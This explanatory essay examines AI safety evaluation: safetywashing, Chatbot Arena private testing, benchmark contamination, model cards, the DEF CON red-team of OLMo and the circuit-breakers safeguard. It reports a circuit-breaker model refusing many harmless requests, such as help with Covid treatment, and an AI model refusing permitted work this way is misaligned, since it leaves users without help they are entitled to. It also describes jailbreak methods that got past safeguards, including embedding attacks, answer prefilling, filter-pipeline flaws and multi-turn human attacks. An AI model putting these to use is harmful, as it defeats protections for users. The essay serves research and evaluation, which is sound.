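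| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY and GPQA count as safety benchmarks here because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability.

The choice of formula can decide whether a benchmark closely tracks accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, adds the mismatch between the two to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an answer is right. Lower scores are better. A model with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence in each answer has a mismatch of 0 and a Brier score of 0.09. If both figures are 60%, the mismatch is still 0, but the score is 0.24. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a formula that measures only the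 mismatch had a 20.1% correlation.

A group could therefore raise its results on MT-Bench or TruthfulQA by starting from a stronger base model, and describe the gain as alignment or truthfulness. This would not work on jailbreak tests, because more capable models did somewhat worse on them. That limits how much safetywashing can explain, since a claim that a model resists jailbreaks needs evidence other than greater capability.

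The study offers little evidence that authors do this. Its clearest example is a company, Google DeepMind, which reported one part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety metric. BBQ included that part only as a comparison, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability. The study also suggests that researchers may present capability work as safety work to appeal to funders, which would be an academic incentive, but it has no data on grant applications to support this.

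### Objections to the correlations

A benchmark can track capability and still measure something that matters for safety. Stating fewer falsehoods is good even if the improvement comes only from making the model larger. *Safetywashing* accepts this, but argues that safety research should concentrate on problems that larger models alone won't solve.

Their correlations are also calculated across different models, whereas a university group often compares one base model before and after its own fine-tuning. Much of the model's ability stays the same, so a gain on TruthfulQA could be a real effect of the training. The researchers reply that people tend to stop following rules about how a benchmark should be used. They note that people proposed measures for image recognition that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them.

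The sample is also small. If the 26 models were independent, a standard approximation would put the 95% interval for Chatbot Arena's 62.1% at about 31% to 81%, from "low" to as high as TruthfulQA. Several models come from the same families, so they are not fully independent. Missing error margins are a general problem in this field. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 papers on benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

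The 81.2% figure for TruthfulQA is for a version in which the model picks one correct answer, while the Open LLM Leaderboard used a version that gives credit across several correct answers. Even a strong correlation can have exceptions. Zephyr scored lower than Llama 2 70B Chat on MMLU, 61.4 to 69.8, but more than 12 points higher on TruthfulQA.

A benchmark that correlates weakly with capability may be measuring something other than safety, or mostly noise. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks of the same ability usually agreed. Benchmarks labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often did not, and their correlations were frequently near zero or negative. The study does not treat this as proof of bad design, because refusal may involve several separate skills. *Safety Benchmarks as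 Measurement Instruments* (2026) also describes substantial disagreement among safety benchmarks.

Authors with a model to promote may find disagreement among refusal benchmarks more useful than safetywashing. If the benchmarks rank models differently, a group can try several and probably find one on which its model does well. Most of those tests are also narrow. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed used only isolated, single-turn exchanges. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, points out that the *Safetywashing* method does not include matched reruns of the same agent task.

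The researchers had a stake in the results, since two of them led the work on HarmBench, which supplied the harmful requests for the jailbreak tests. The team found that those tests measured something distinct from capability. But it also found that ETHICS, which the Center for AI Safety's director Dan Hendrycks helped create, was among the benchmarks most open to safetywashing, so the method did not simply favour its own work.

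### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Authors can also improve a score by taking a test many times and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models. The researchers found that Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and publish a score only for the one they chose to release. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 that Google tested in the same period, and none from academic labs.

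Testing many versions raises the expected score even if the versions are identical, because each rating contains some luck. If the ratings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of σ, then

expected best rating ≈ true rating + σ × m(N)

where m(N) grows with the number of versions, from 0 for one version to about 1.5 for 10 and 2.0 for 27. When σ is 10 points, a developer that submits 27 copies of one model and keeps the best rating can expect to gain about 20 points.

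Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They submitted two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model from Cohere, the company where many of them worked. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs.

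Arena, the organisation that now runs the site, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. It estimated that private testing gave a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this shrank to nothing as new users voted. The paper had suggested a far larger benefit based on a simulation, but Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of model quality arbitrarily. The paper's own figures are inconsistent, with one passage giving a benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions and another about 50 points for 20 versions.

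Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an unfair gain. Arena's figure covers gains from luck, which new votes remove. Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differed in quality, and a developer that picks the best of those keeps its advantage. Arena considers this a proper use of the leaderboard because it helps developers find their best model. But a developer with 27 attempts can still overtake a rival that has better models on average and only one attempt, and the public never sees the 26 lower scores. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response on social media had skipped this point.

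Arena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and to mark retired models. It also promised to label a model's score provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. It did not accept the main recommendation of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which was to publish every score. NeurIPS accepted the paper later in 2025. The abstract on the conference's page attributes the 27 private models to "one provider" and no longer names Meta.

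Academic groups were mostly at a disadvantage on Chatbot Arena. They had no private tests and received very little of the data Arena produces, which developers can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of this data. That was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs such as Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI, which received less than 1%. Arena countered that open models had 40.9% of the votes, not 8.8%. These figures differ mostly because they count different things. The paper estimated 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for other open-weight models, or 38.6% together. Most of that 38.6% probably went to companies such as Meta and Google, so universities benefited little from it.

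Training on Arena data may improve a model's scores. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

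LMSYS, the academic group that created Chatbot Arena, gained enormous influence from it. Other universities had little chance of topping the board, so it is a weak explanation for their safety claims. The dispute over the board is about ratings for preferred answers, and neither side's evidence concerns safety wording. A developer can gain 20 points without writing anything about safety.

### Soofi S and the withdrawn GPQA scores

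A German case from July 2026 shows how an inflated score can arise without anyone choosing the best of many results. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) presents Soofi S, a model that uses about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters at a time. TU Darmstadt, the University of Würzburg and the Berliner Hochschule für Technik worked on the project with the research centres DFKI, L3S, Lamarr and hessian.AI, two Fraunhofer institutes, and the companies ellamind and Merantix Momentum. The German AI association, KI Bundesverband, coordinated it, and the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy funded it.

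The consortium pretrained the model itself on about 27 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, using up to 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which was far beyond the means of a typical university group. It released the training data in unusual detail, and outsiders soon found questions from the GPQA benchmark in it. Having test questions in the training data, known as contamination, inflates a model's score.

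The GPQA test questions entered the training data through a small dataset called QA-base, which made up about 0.05% of the material for the later part of training. The team had meant QA-base to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, which is an accepted way to train. Most benchmarks keep practice questions separate from test questions. GPQA has only test questions, but Hugging Face labels them "train" by default, and the team's software selected questions by label. As a result, the software paraphrased GPQA's test questions in English and German.

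The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the test, rose from 32.3 to 43.4 over this stage of training. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from contamination. The model also gained 9.0 points on the science and maths part of MMLU and 18.3 on a coding test over the same period, so the team did not find the 11-point gain on GPQA-Diamond suspicious.

Droste and colleagues confirmed the error and took responsibility for it. In the revised paper they removed GPQA from every table and figure, recalculated every model's average without it, and withdrew another group of results that had included it. They also released a corrected dataset and described the incident on the model card. Soofi S still has the highest averages of the fully open models in their comparison, with 77.3 in English against the runner-up's 75.8, and 85.3 in German against 79.4.

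This looks like an honest error. Outsiders could spot the test questions in the published dataset, and the team then found the cause in its own software and corrected the results, to its own disadvantage. The same paper describes another mistake, which lowered a score. The team's test software had cut off long answers to maths problems, giving Soofi S 9.8 on a benchmark where it scored 79.4 after the fix. The paper credits outsiders with finding the GPQA error but not this one. A team will look for a bug when a strong model scores 9.8, but has little reason to when it sees a plausible improvement. Honest researchers can therefore publish scores that are too high on average, because they catch more of the errors that lower their scores.

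Openness made the error easier to find, so a group that didn't release its data might have kept its GPQA score. Contamination is also hard to avoid. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, traced MMLU questions to a website whose text was in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Critics also disputed the scores of K2 Think, a 2025 model from MBZUAI.

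The Soofi S paper makes claims about ability, not safety. Its tests cover subjects such as code, maths, general knowledge and German, and nothing in it suggests that competition for rank changed how the team described the model's safety. But when the team searched QA-base for similar mistakes, it found test questions from three more benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Although the team had never reported a TruthfulQA score for Soofi S, it disclosed the problem so that later testers would not mistake a high score for a real result.

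## The model page on Hugging Face, and the public test of OLMo

The Soofi S team described its contamination error on the model's Hugging Face page. Authors write these pages, called model cards, without peer review, and the site shows each card beside the model's downloads and likes. If a card's wording can attract users, authors have a reason to write whatever does so. Outsiders can also check a model against its card, as several hundred hackers did in 2024 with OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

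### How users find a model

Hugging Face lists about 3 million models, sorted by "Trending" by default. Users can filter the list by task, size, software library and app. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) cites the company's 2023 definition of trending models as those with the most likes over a given period. The formula may have changed since.

Laufer and colleagues describe the metadata behind each model page. It includes likes, downloads, a trending score, and tags for details such as the licence, the languages and any linked paper. A model made by altering an existing one, called a derivative, also has a tag naming its parent. A derivative can therefore lead users back to its parent, much as imitations of Alpaca drew attention to Stanford's original. Alibaba seems to have gained the most from this. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than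 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. By late November the figure had passed 170,000, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

The most liked models on Hugging Face are rarely the most downloaded. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* cites recent studies in which only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded in the first seven months of 2026. None of the 25 most downloaded models was released that year. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is several years old and turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare them. It had about 1.55 billion downloads in those seven months. Likes come mostly around a model's launch. Hugging Face's spring report found that engagement with a model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a model may get most of its attention before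 any outsider has tested it.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for a particular file, usually a small configuration file, as one download, so programs that load a model repeatedly raise its total. For example, vLLM, a popular tool for running language models, automatically downloads one of Meta's old models whenever vLLM's developers test their code.

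*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) corrected for some of this with Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This exclusion removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. The public figures for 2026 are just as lopsided. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of all downloads.

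Longpre and colleagues also took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models recurred, leaving 2,875 different ones, which made up 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report gives the same 49.6% but attributes it to "the top 200 most downloaded models", which makes downloads look far more concentrated than they are. The report's four authors had all co-written the paper and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so this was probably a careless summary of their own work.

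Universities received 9.2% of the downloads of these leading models in 2025, about the same share as in earlier years. Companies' share fell from 69.2% in the period up to 2022 to 37.0%. These figures cover models for images, speech and search as well as chatbots. Among models with a stated size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, so a university's 7-billion-parameter chat model competes with all the other larger models for the remaining 17%.

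Many users may never see the original authors' card. Longpre and colleagues found that more than 22% of downloads of recent models came from three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, for example by compressing them to run on a laptop. Someone who downloads a repackaged copy sees the repackager's card, which may lack the original warnings, as happened with Alpaca.

### What model cards leave out

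On 1 October 2022, when Liang and colleagues collected their data, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a card, but these received 90.5% of the downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords associated with each of the standard sections:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
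| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

About three quarters of the cards described the model's training, but fewer than one in five discussed its limits, and even fewer had an evaluation section. The share with a limitations section was also falling over time. Among the 100 most downloaded models, nearly nine in ten limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production use, compared with only 11.6% of limitations sections across all cards. In the evaluation sections, authors tended to report one average for a whole test set, which can hide systematic failures on particular kinds of input.

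Liang and colleagues see "an increasing reluctance to address the limitations of models" in these numbers. Lack of time would also explain them, because authors can paste training settings into the card from a file, but need further tests to describe a model's limits. An internal study at Hugging Face found that users considered the sections on limitations and intended uses the hardest to write. The few sections on environmental impact also suggest that effort matters, since about 85% of them came from tools that write part of the card automatically. The keyword search may also have missed authors who discussed limits in other words.

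The data predate ChatGPT and Alpaca, so they include few of the kind of chatbots that now come with safety claims. According to Laufer and colleagues, 67% of models had a card by July 2025, but half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, but information about interpretability (how the model arrives at its outputs) in only about 20%. The evaluation figure is much higher than in 2022, but the sample was small and the method different, so the increase doesn't establish that cards have improved.

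### Do better cards bring more downloads?

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards for them, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team added 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly picked 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged.

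They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, dividing each model's figures by its own earlier average so that the largest models would not dominate. The estimate is then a difference between two differences:

effect of cards = change in models with new cards − change in comparison models

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect is about zero. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the comparison models.

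The experiment, with its comparison group, is better evidence than the correlation between long cards and popularity, which Liang and colleagues also found. Cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, against 191 for all cards. In the experiment, the same models had a short card or none one week and a long one the next, so differences in staff between makers can't simply explain a rise in downloads. The comparison group also controls for trends that affect all models equally.

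The disagreement between the two batches is a serious problem. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people download fewer models during the holiday. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks after the change for both batches. The holiday should also have affected the comparison models, which are there to account for such effects. A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%. Weighting the batches by the precision of their results gives about 3%, because the first batch's result was much more precise. Neither figure subtracts the change in the comparison models.

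Liang and colleagues also don't say that they randomly chose which models received new cards. If the co-author preferred models that were easy to document, or that people had recently started to discuss, those models might have gained users anyway. Because the site counts every automatic request, a few new users whose software requests a model often could account for much of a 29% rise in downloads.

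The experiment therefore weakly supports the claim that adding a card increases downloads, and only for popular models that had little documentation. In their abstract, Liang and colleagues call the cards "moderately correlated" with the increase, which suits the evidence better than the wording in their introduction, where they write that adding cards "resulted in" it.

The result is even less useful for studying safety claims, because each new card changed many things at once, including the instructions for running the model and the description of its intended use. A test of the word "safe" would need to randomly show each visitor one of two versions of the same card that differed only in that word.

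### Two days of attacks on OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit research institute that, like a university group, publishes models together with papers about them. In August 2024 it let the public try to prove OLMo's model card wrong at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) is the organisers' own account of the event, which they planned in three months.

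The organisers had deliberately filled the model card with claims that the model could not meet, so they were joking when they told the audience at the opening that the hackers would find no flaws. Over two days, 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had for rewards.

The model's behaviour counted as a flaw only if it fell outside the intent and scope that its developers had documented. This required a new model card, because OLMo's existing documentation was mostly benchmark scores, and readers cannot learn from a score alone how well the developers expect the model to perform, or for which uses. In the new card, the developers stated that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and that a second model, WildGuard, would filter out harmful requests and answers.

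A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety, judged each report on three criteria:

- **Significance:** whether the problem mattered.
- **Evidence:** whether the data supported the report.
- **Consistency:** whether the behaviour contradicted the card.

The panel was judging its own product, which could have made it too strict. The risk was smaller because volunteers helped participants argue their case and the software recorded every prompt and answer. The record also prevented participants from showing the panel only the failures. In several reports, spot checks found that the data did not support the argument.

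The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had shown only one example of a type of failure the panel already knew about. Because a model's answers vary at random, one bad answer does not contradict a claim about how the model usually behaves. Participants had to show that a failure was systematic, which most had never done before.

During the first day the panel split the rewards into $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, and by the end of the day the panel paid for jailbreaks only as part of a systematic demonstration. One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and this change, but kept going. He won $2,350, nearly a third of the money paid out, including two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.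 McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

They do not say how many of the 200 reports the panel accepted, but the payments allow a rough estimate. If every reward apart from the bonus was either $50 or $500, the panel paid for between 20 and 110 reports.

Most participants attacked the filter. While reading their reports, the panel discovered that the filter was more permissive than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer, and OLMo could still comply. Neither model's test results would have revealed this, because the weakness was in how the organisers had connected the two. McGregor and colleagues concluded that developers should document the safety of the whole system that people use. This is difficult for an open-weight model,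 because downloaders can leave out the filter, as they could with Vicuna's.

A policy researcher instead tested the claim that OLMo supported all common uses. Because the card did not exclude legal advice, he asked OLMo for some, and it readily gave it, sometimes with invented or incorrect information. The panel accepted his report and added a statement to the card that the model was not for legal advice. The Allen Institute had already excluded this use in another document, which the participants had not seen.

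McGregor and colleagues write that this change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistakes of lawyers who filed court documents with case law invented by a chatbot. They did not measure this effect, which depends on users reading the card. They also expected the jailbreaks to help with the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard. For future events, they recommended publishing examples of successful reports, letting participants label answers as harmful or harmless, and recruiting judges with expertise in subjects such as law and medicine.

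### Why a vague card is safer for its authors

Suppose the makers of Heron, the invented model introduced earlier, claim that it refuses at least 95% of openly worded harmful requests on a named test, as scored by a named judge. An outsider gives the model 200 new requests of the same kind, and it refuses 180. If the true rate were 95%, a result this low would occur only about 3 times in 1,000, so the claim is almost certainly wrong.

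If Heron's makers write only that it is "safe and aligned", no test result would force them to withdraw the claim. When the outsider gets the same 180 refusals, the makers can reply that 90% is safe enough, that the requests were unrealistic, or that by "aligned" they meant that Heron follows instructions. McGregor and colleagues make the same point about OLMo's documentation, arguing that unless developers state what they intend a model to do, nobody can show that it does something else.

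Broad claims are different from vague ones. "Supports all common uses" is so broad that one common use going badly was enough to refute it. The claim about legal advice failed within two days. A long table of benchmark scores can look precise but commit its authors to very little if they never explain what the scores mean for users.

This puts careful authors at a disadvantage. As a rough sketch, being precise pays only if

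extra trust from a precise claim > chance of a public refutation × cost of that refutation

Both sides of this comparison depend on who reads the card. A hurried visitor may trust the word "safe" as much as a stated threat model, which makes the left side close to zero. An expert may distrust the word alone and give the authors credit for stating a threat model. The right side is small if a refutation arrives after the first six weeks, when most of the attention has passed, but a public failure could still hurt a young researcher looking for a job.

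The Allen Institute changed these incentives by inviting refutations and paying for them. It lost little when the hackers succeeded, since everyone knew the card was unrealistic, and it got useful reports and a paper from the event. A group that believed its own card would have more to lose. The event therefore shows that outsiders can test a model card in two days if its claims are definite enough, but not that authors would normally welcome the results.

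Developers can also respond to a refutation by changing the card without changing the model. The Allen Institute did this in the case of legal advice. The new card was more accurate, which helped readers who needed a lawyer. But a developer who keeps doing this can end up accurately describing a model that behaves as badly as before. McGregor and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers list the uses they have tested and treat all others as unsupported. That takes more work before release and makes the model sound less impressive, so a group competing for attention has little reason to do it unless its rivals do too.

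The same problem distorts any list of failed safety claims. Auditors can refute only claims precise enough to test, so groups that state their threat model and publish their numbers will appear on such a list more often than groups that simply call their model "safe".

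## Circuit breakers, 2024: a safeguard from a university group and its company

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) published precise numbers for their circuit breakers safeguard, and at least three outside groups tested them within about three months. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* describes how to train a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it begins a harmful answer. Andy Zou was also first author of the string-searching attack that broke Vicuna in 2023. On their company's website, Zou and colleagues present circuit breakers as a response to the concerns that attack raised.

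Nine of the ten authors list Gray Swan, a company that sells protection for AI systems, as an affiliation. Three of the nine also list Carnegie Mellon University, and two also list the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind *Safetywashing*. The tenth author worked at the Center too. Zou belonged to all three organizations. The code is on Gray Swan's GitHub account and the contact address is a company one, so this is only partly university work.

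### Redirecting the signals behind a harmful answer

A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next. Zou and colleagues reasoned that many different jailbreaks lead to the same kinds of harmful answer, so the representations behind those answers should be similar whichever jailbreak the attacker used. A safeguard that acts on those representations would not need to recognise each new jailbreak.

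The method starts with two collections of text. For the first, the researchers had an uncensored model write harmful requests and answers, and removed any that closely resembled HarmBench's standard test requests. Meta's Llama 3 would normally refuse such requests, so they also included harmful answers without the requests, which got the model into the state they wanted to disrupt. The second collection contains text that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations from UltraChat, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, some proper refusals.

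They then keep one frozen copy of the model and train another by adding a small set of extra weights. Suppose h is the frozen copy's representation of a piece of text and h′ is the trained copy's. The training objective has two parts:

rerouting loss (harmful text) = max(0, cos(h, h′))

retain loss (other text) = ‖h − h′‖

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If h were just (3, 4), an unchanged h′ would give a loss of 1, while (4, −3) would give 0. The maximum stops the training from pushing h′ any further once it is perpendicular. The retain loss is the distance between the two representations, so it grows with any change to how the model processes other text. At step t of T, the training minimises

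total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

where α is a constant. Nearly all the weight is on disruption at first, and by the last step the two parts count equally.

When a model with circuit breakers starts on a harmful answer, it usually refuses or trails off into gibberish. Training compared representations at layers 10 and 20 over 150 steps of 16 examples each, and took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. Mazeika and colleagues had used almost 400 times as much GPU time to train their HarmBench model against a single attack.

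### The original results

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to two chat models that companies had already trained, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Gray Swan released the resulting checkpoints in July 2024. The paper also covers Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods. Gray Swan kept Cygnet's weights private. These are some of the attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent:

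| Attack | Mistral | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 | With circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by another model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| String search | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Attacker supplies the answer's first words | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
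| Altered internal signals | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Average, including four attacks not shown | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Scores on MT-Bench and on the Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks fell by less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues' model still did better than the circuit breakers against the string search it had trained on, at 7.8%, but its average was 31.7%. The circuit breakers were not trained on any of these attacks, so their low average is good evidence that they generalise across attacks. They generalised less well across kinds of harm. When the researchers trained on one category, such as cybercrime, protection in other categories depended on how similar they were to it.

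In their abstract, Zou and colleagues wrote that circuit breakers prevent harmful output "without sacrificing utility—even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". They also wrote that, to their knowledge, Cygnet was the first convincing demonstration that a technique could greatly improve the balance between capability and harmlessness.

Some of the paper's wording overstates its results. According to the abstract, circuit breakers let a model that reads images "reliably withstand" attacks hidden in pictures, but 14.3% of those attacks succeeded. The claimed fall in harmful output for Cygnet was roughly two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but the averages in the table give a factor of about 48. The most important limit is that the work focuses on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. This limit appears in the conclusion but not in the abstract.

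### From 9.6% to 100%

Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone typing a prompt can use only the embeddings of real tokens, but someone with the weights can insert any numbers and adjust them until the model starts to comply. Zou and colleagues had tried this, and it worked on 15.7% of requests against the Mistral checkpoint and 9.6% against Llama 3.

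In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) of the Technical University of Munich repeated the test with a few changes to the attack. They introduced the changes one at a time and reached a 100% success rate on both checkpoints. Schwinn was also the first author of the paper that Zou and colleagues cite for this attack.

The models and the type of attack were the same, so the original figures were due more to a weak test than to a strong safeguard. Schwinn and Geisler also broke other models with the same attack, so this isn't evidence that circuit breakers are worse than rival safeguards.

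Zou and colleagues called embedding attacks "unrealistically strong", which is reasonable for a chatbot behind a company's website but much less so for a checkpoint that anyone can download. But an attacker with the weights has easier options, such as retraining the model (which later auditors tried on the same checkpoint) or downloading one without safeguards, so the 100% result adds little practical danger. It still removes a piece of evidence that Zou and colleagues had relied on, because they presented attacks on embeddings and internal signals as stand-ins for the worst an attacker could do.

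This is probably an honest error that, like the Soofi S team's, went unnoticed because the result looked plausible. Schwinn and Geisler thank the original authors for their help, which suggests that those authors cooperated with the correction.

### Covid, Python and other suspicious subjects

A few days after the code came out, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) examined whether the Llama 3 checkpoint had become too cautious. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the original model refused 4% of requests and the one with circuit breakers refused 38.5%.

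Zou and colleagues had run their own check with 500 harmless requests that people had sent to GPT-4, taken from a collection called WildChat. Refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

Both sets of figures seem to be right. In the discussion under *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the post's authors reports running 200 WildChat requests and getting numbers similar to the paper's. WildChat shows how often an ordinary user would be refused, while OR-Bench tests the model's behaviour near the line between harmless and harmful. Near that line, the model seemed to react to individual words. It refused to help someone with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law", and to respond when a user merely mentioned a neighbour who dealt drugs.

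One commenter thought some of these refusals were fine, because asking how to install Python "without unauthorized access" is odd enough that a refusal does little damage. Another pointed out that the model was doing more than matching words, since it correctly refused harmful requests in French.

The post's author replied that the easiest way to catch more harmful requests is to refuse more requests of every kind. Part of the fall in attack success may have come from refusing more often, and the benchmarks behind "without sacrificing utility" were unlikely to reveal this, because a model can refuse far more harmless requests without scoring lower on MT-Bench or the Open LLM Leaderboard.

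Thompson and Sklar got past the safeguard in two other ways. Automated attacks usually search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a particular phrase, such as "Sure, here are instructions". Thompson and Sklar aimed for a different opening and found what they called a moderate vulnerability. They found a more serious one with an attack guided by the model's internal signals.

A commenter objected that the first attack was tuned and tested on the same single request. One of the authors answered that it had taken only four openings to find one that worked. The commenter was more interested in how much extra work circuit breakers make for an attacker, which one success can't show. Despite their criticism, the post's author called the paper "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

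### Thirty minutes with a human attacker

All the attacks in the original paper take place within a single turn. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers who could attack over several turns of conversation. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which tests models commercially. They tested four safeguards, all built on Llama 3 8B, using 240 HarmBench requests.

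Up to three testers tried each request for at most 30 minutes each, without seeing one another's attempts. They worked through a chat window and had no access to the weights. An answer counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o judged it harmful. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on every safeguard except Cygnet, whose figures they took from the original paper.

| Safeguard | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Human testers |
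|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, released checkpoint | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| LAT, which trains against disturbed internal signals | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report success rates above 70% against defences with single-digit rates under automated attack. This is true of Cygnet and LAT, but not of the downloadable circuit-breaker checkpoint, where the testers succeeded on 51.7% of requests, or of DERTA, which did not have single-digit rates in their own tests. People who write about attacks also benefit from a striking number. Anyone who quotes the 70% figure against "circuit breakers" should say that it belongs to Cygnet.

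Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing the human and automated columns. The human attacks could use several turns, several people and a choice of three randomness settings, while each automated attack had one turn. Comparisons involving Cygnet need even more care, because the original authors may have given it different background instructions. On Gray Swan's own chat site, the conversation ends as soon as the circuit breaker triggers, but the version Li and colleagues used let it continue. They therefore counted only the 169 successes that came before the circuit breaker triggered. Including the later ones would have raised the rate to 77.5%.

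There is also no result from human testers for the original Llama 3, so the effect of circuit breakers on their attacks is unknown. If the same testers had broken the original model 95% of the time, circuit breakers would have stopped nearly half of their successful attacks, but almost none if they had broken it 55% of the time.

In automated tests on the released checkpoint, Li and colleagues got 5.4% for PAIR, compared with the original 7.5%, and 2.9% for the string search, compared with 2.5%. A separate team with its own set-up thus confirmed that circuit breakers hold up well against standard single-turn attacks. However, two of the team's members had written HarmBench with Zou, Phan and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, all of whom also worked on the circuit-breaker paper.

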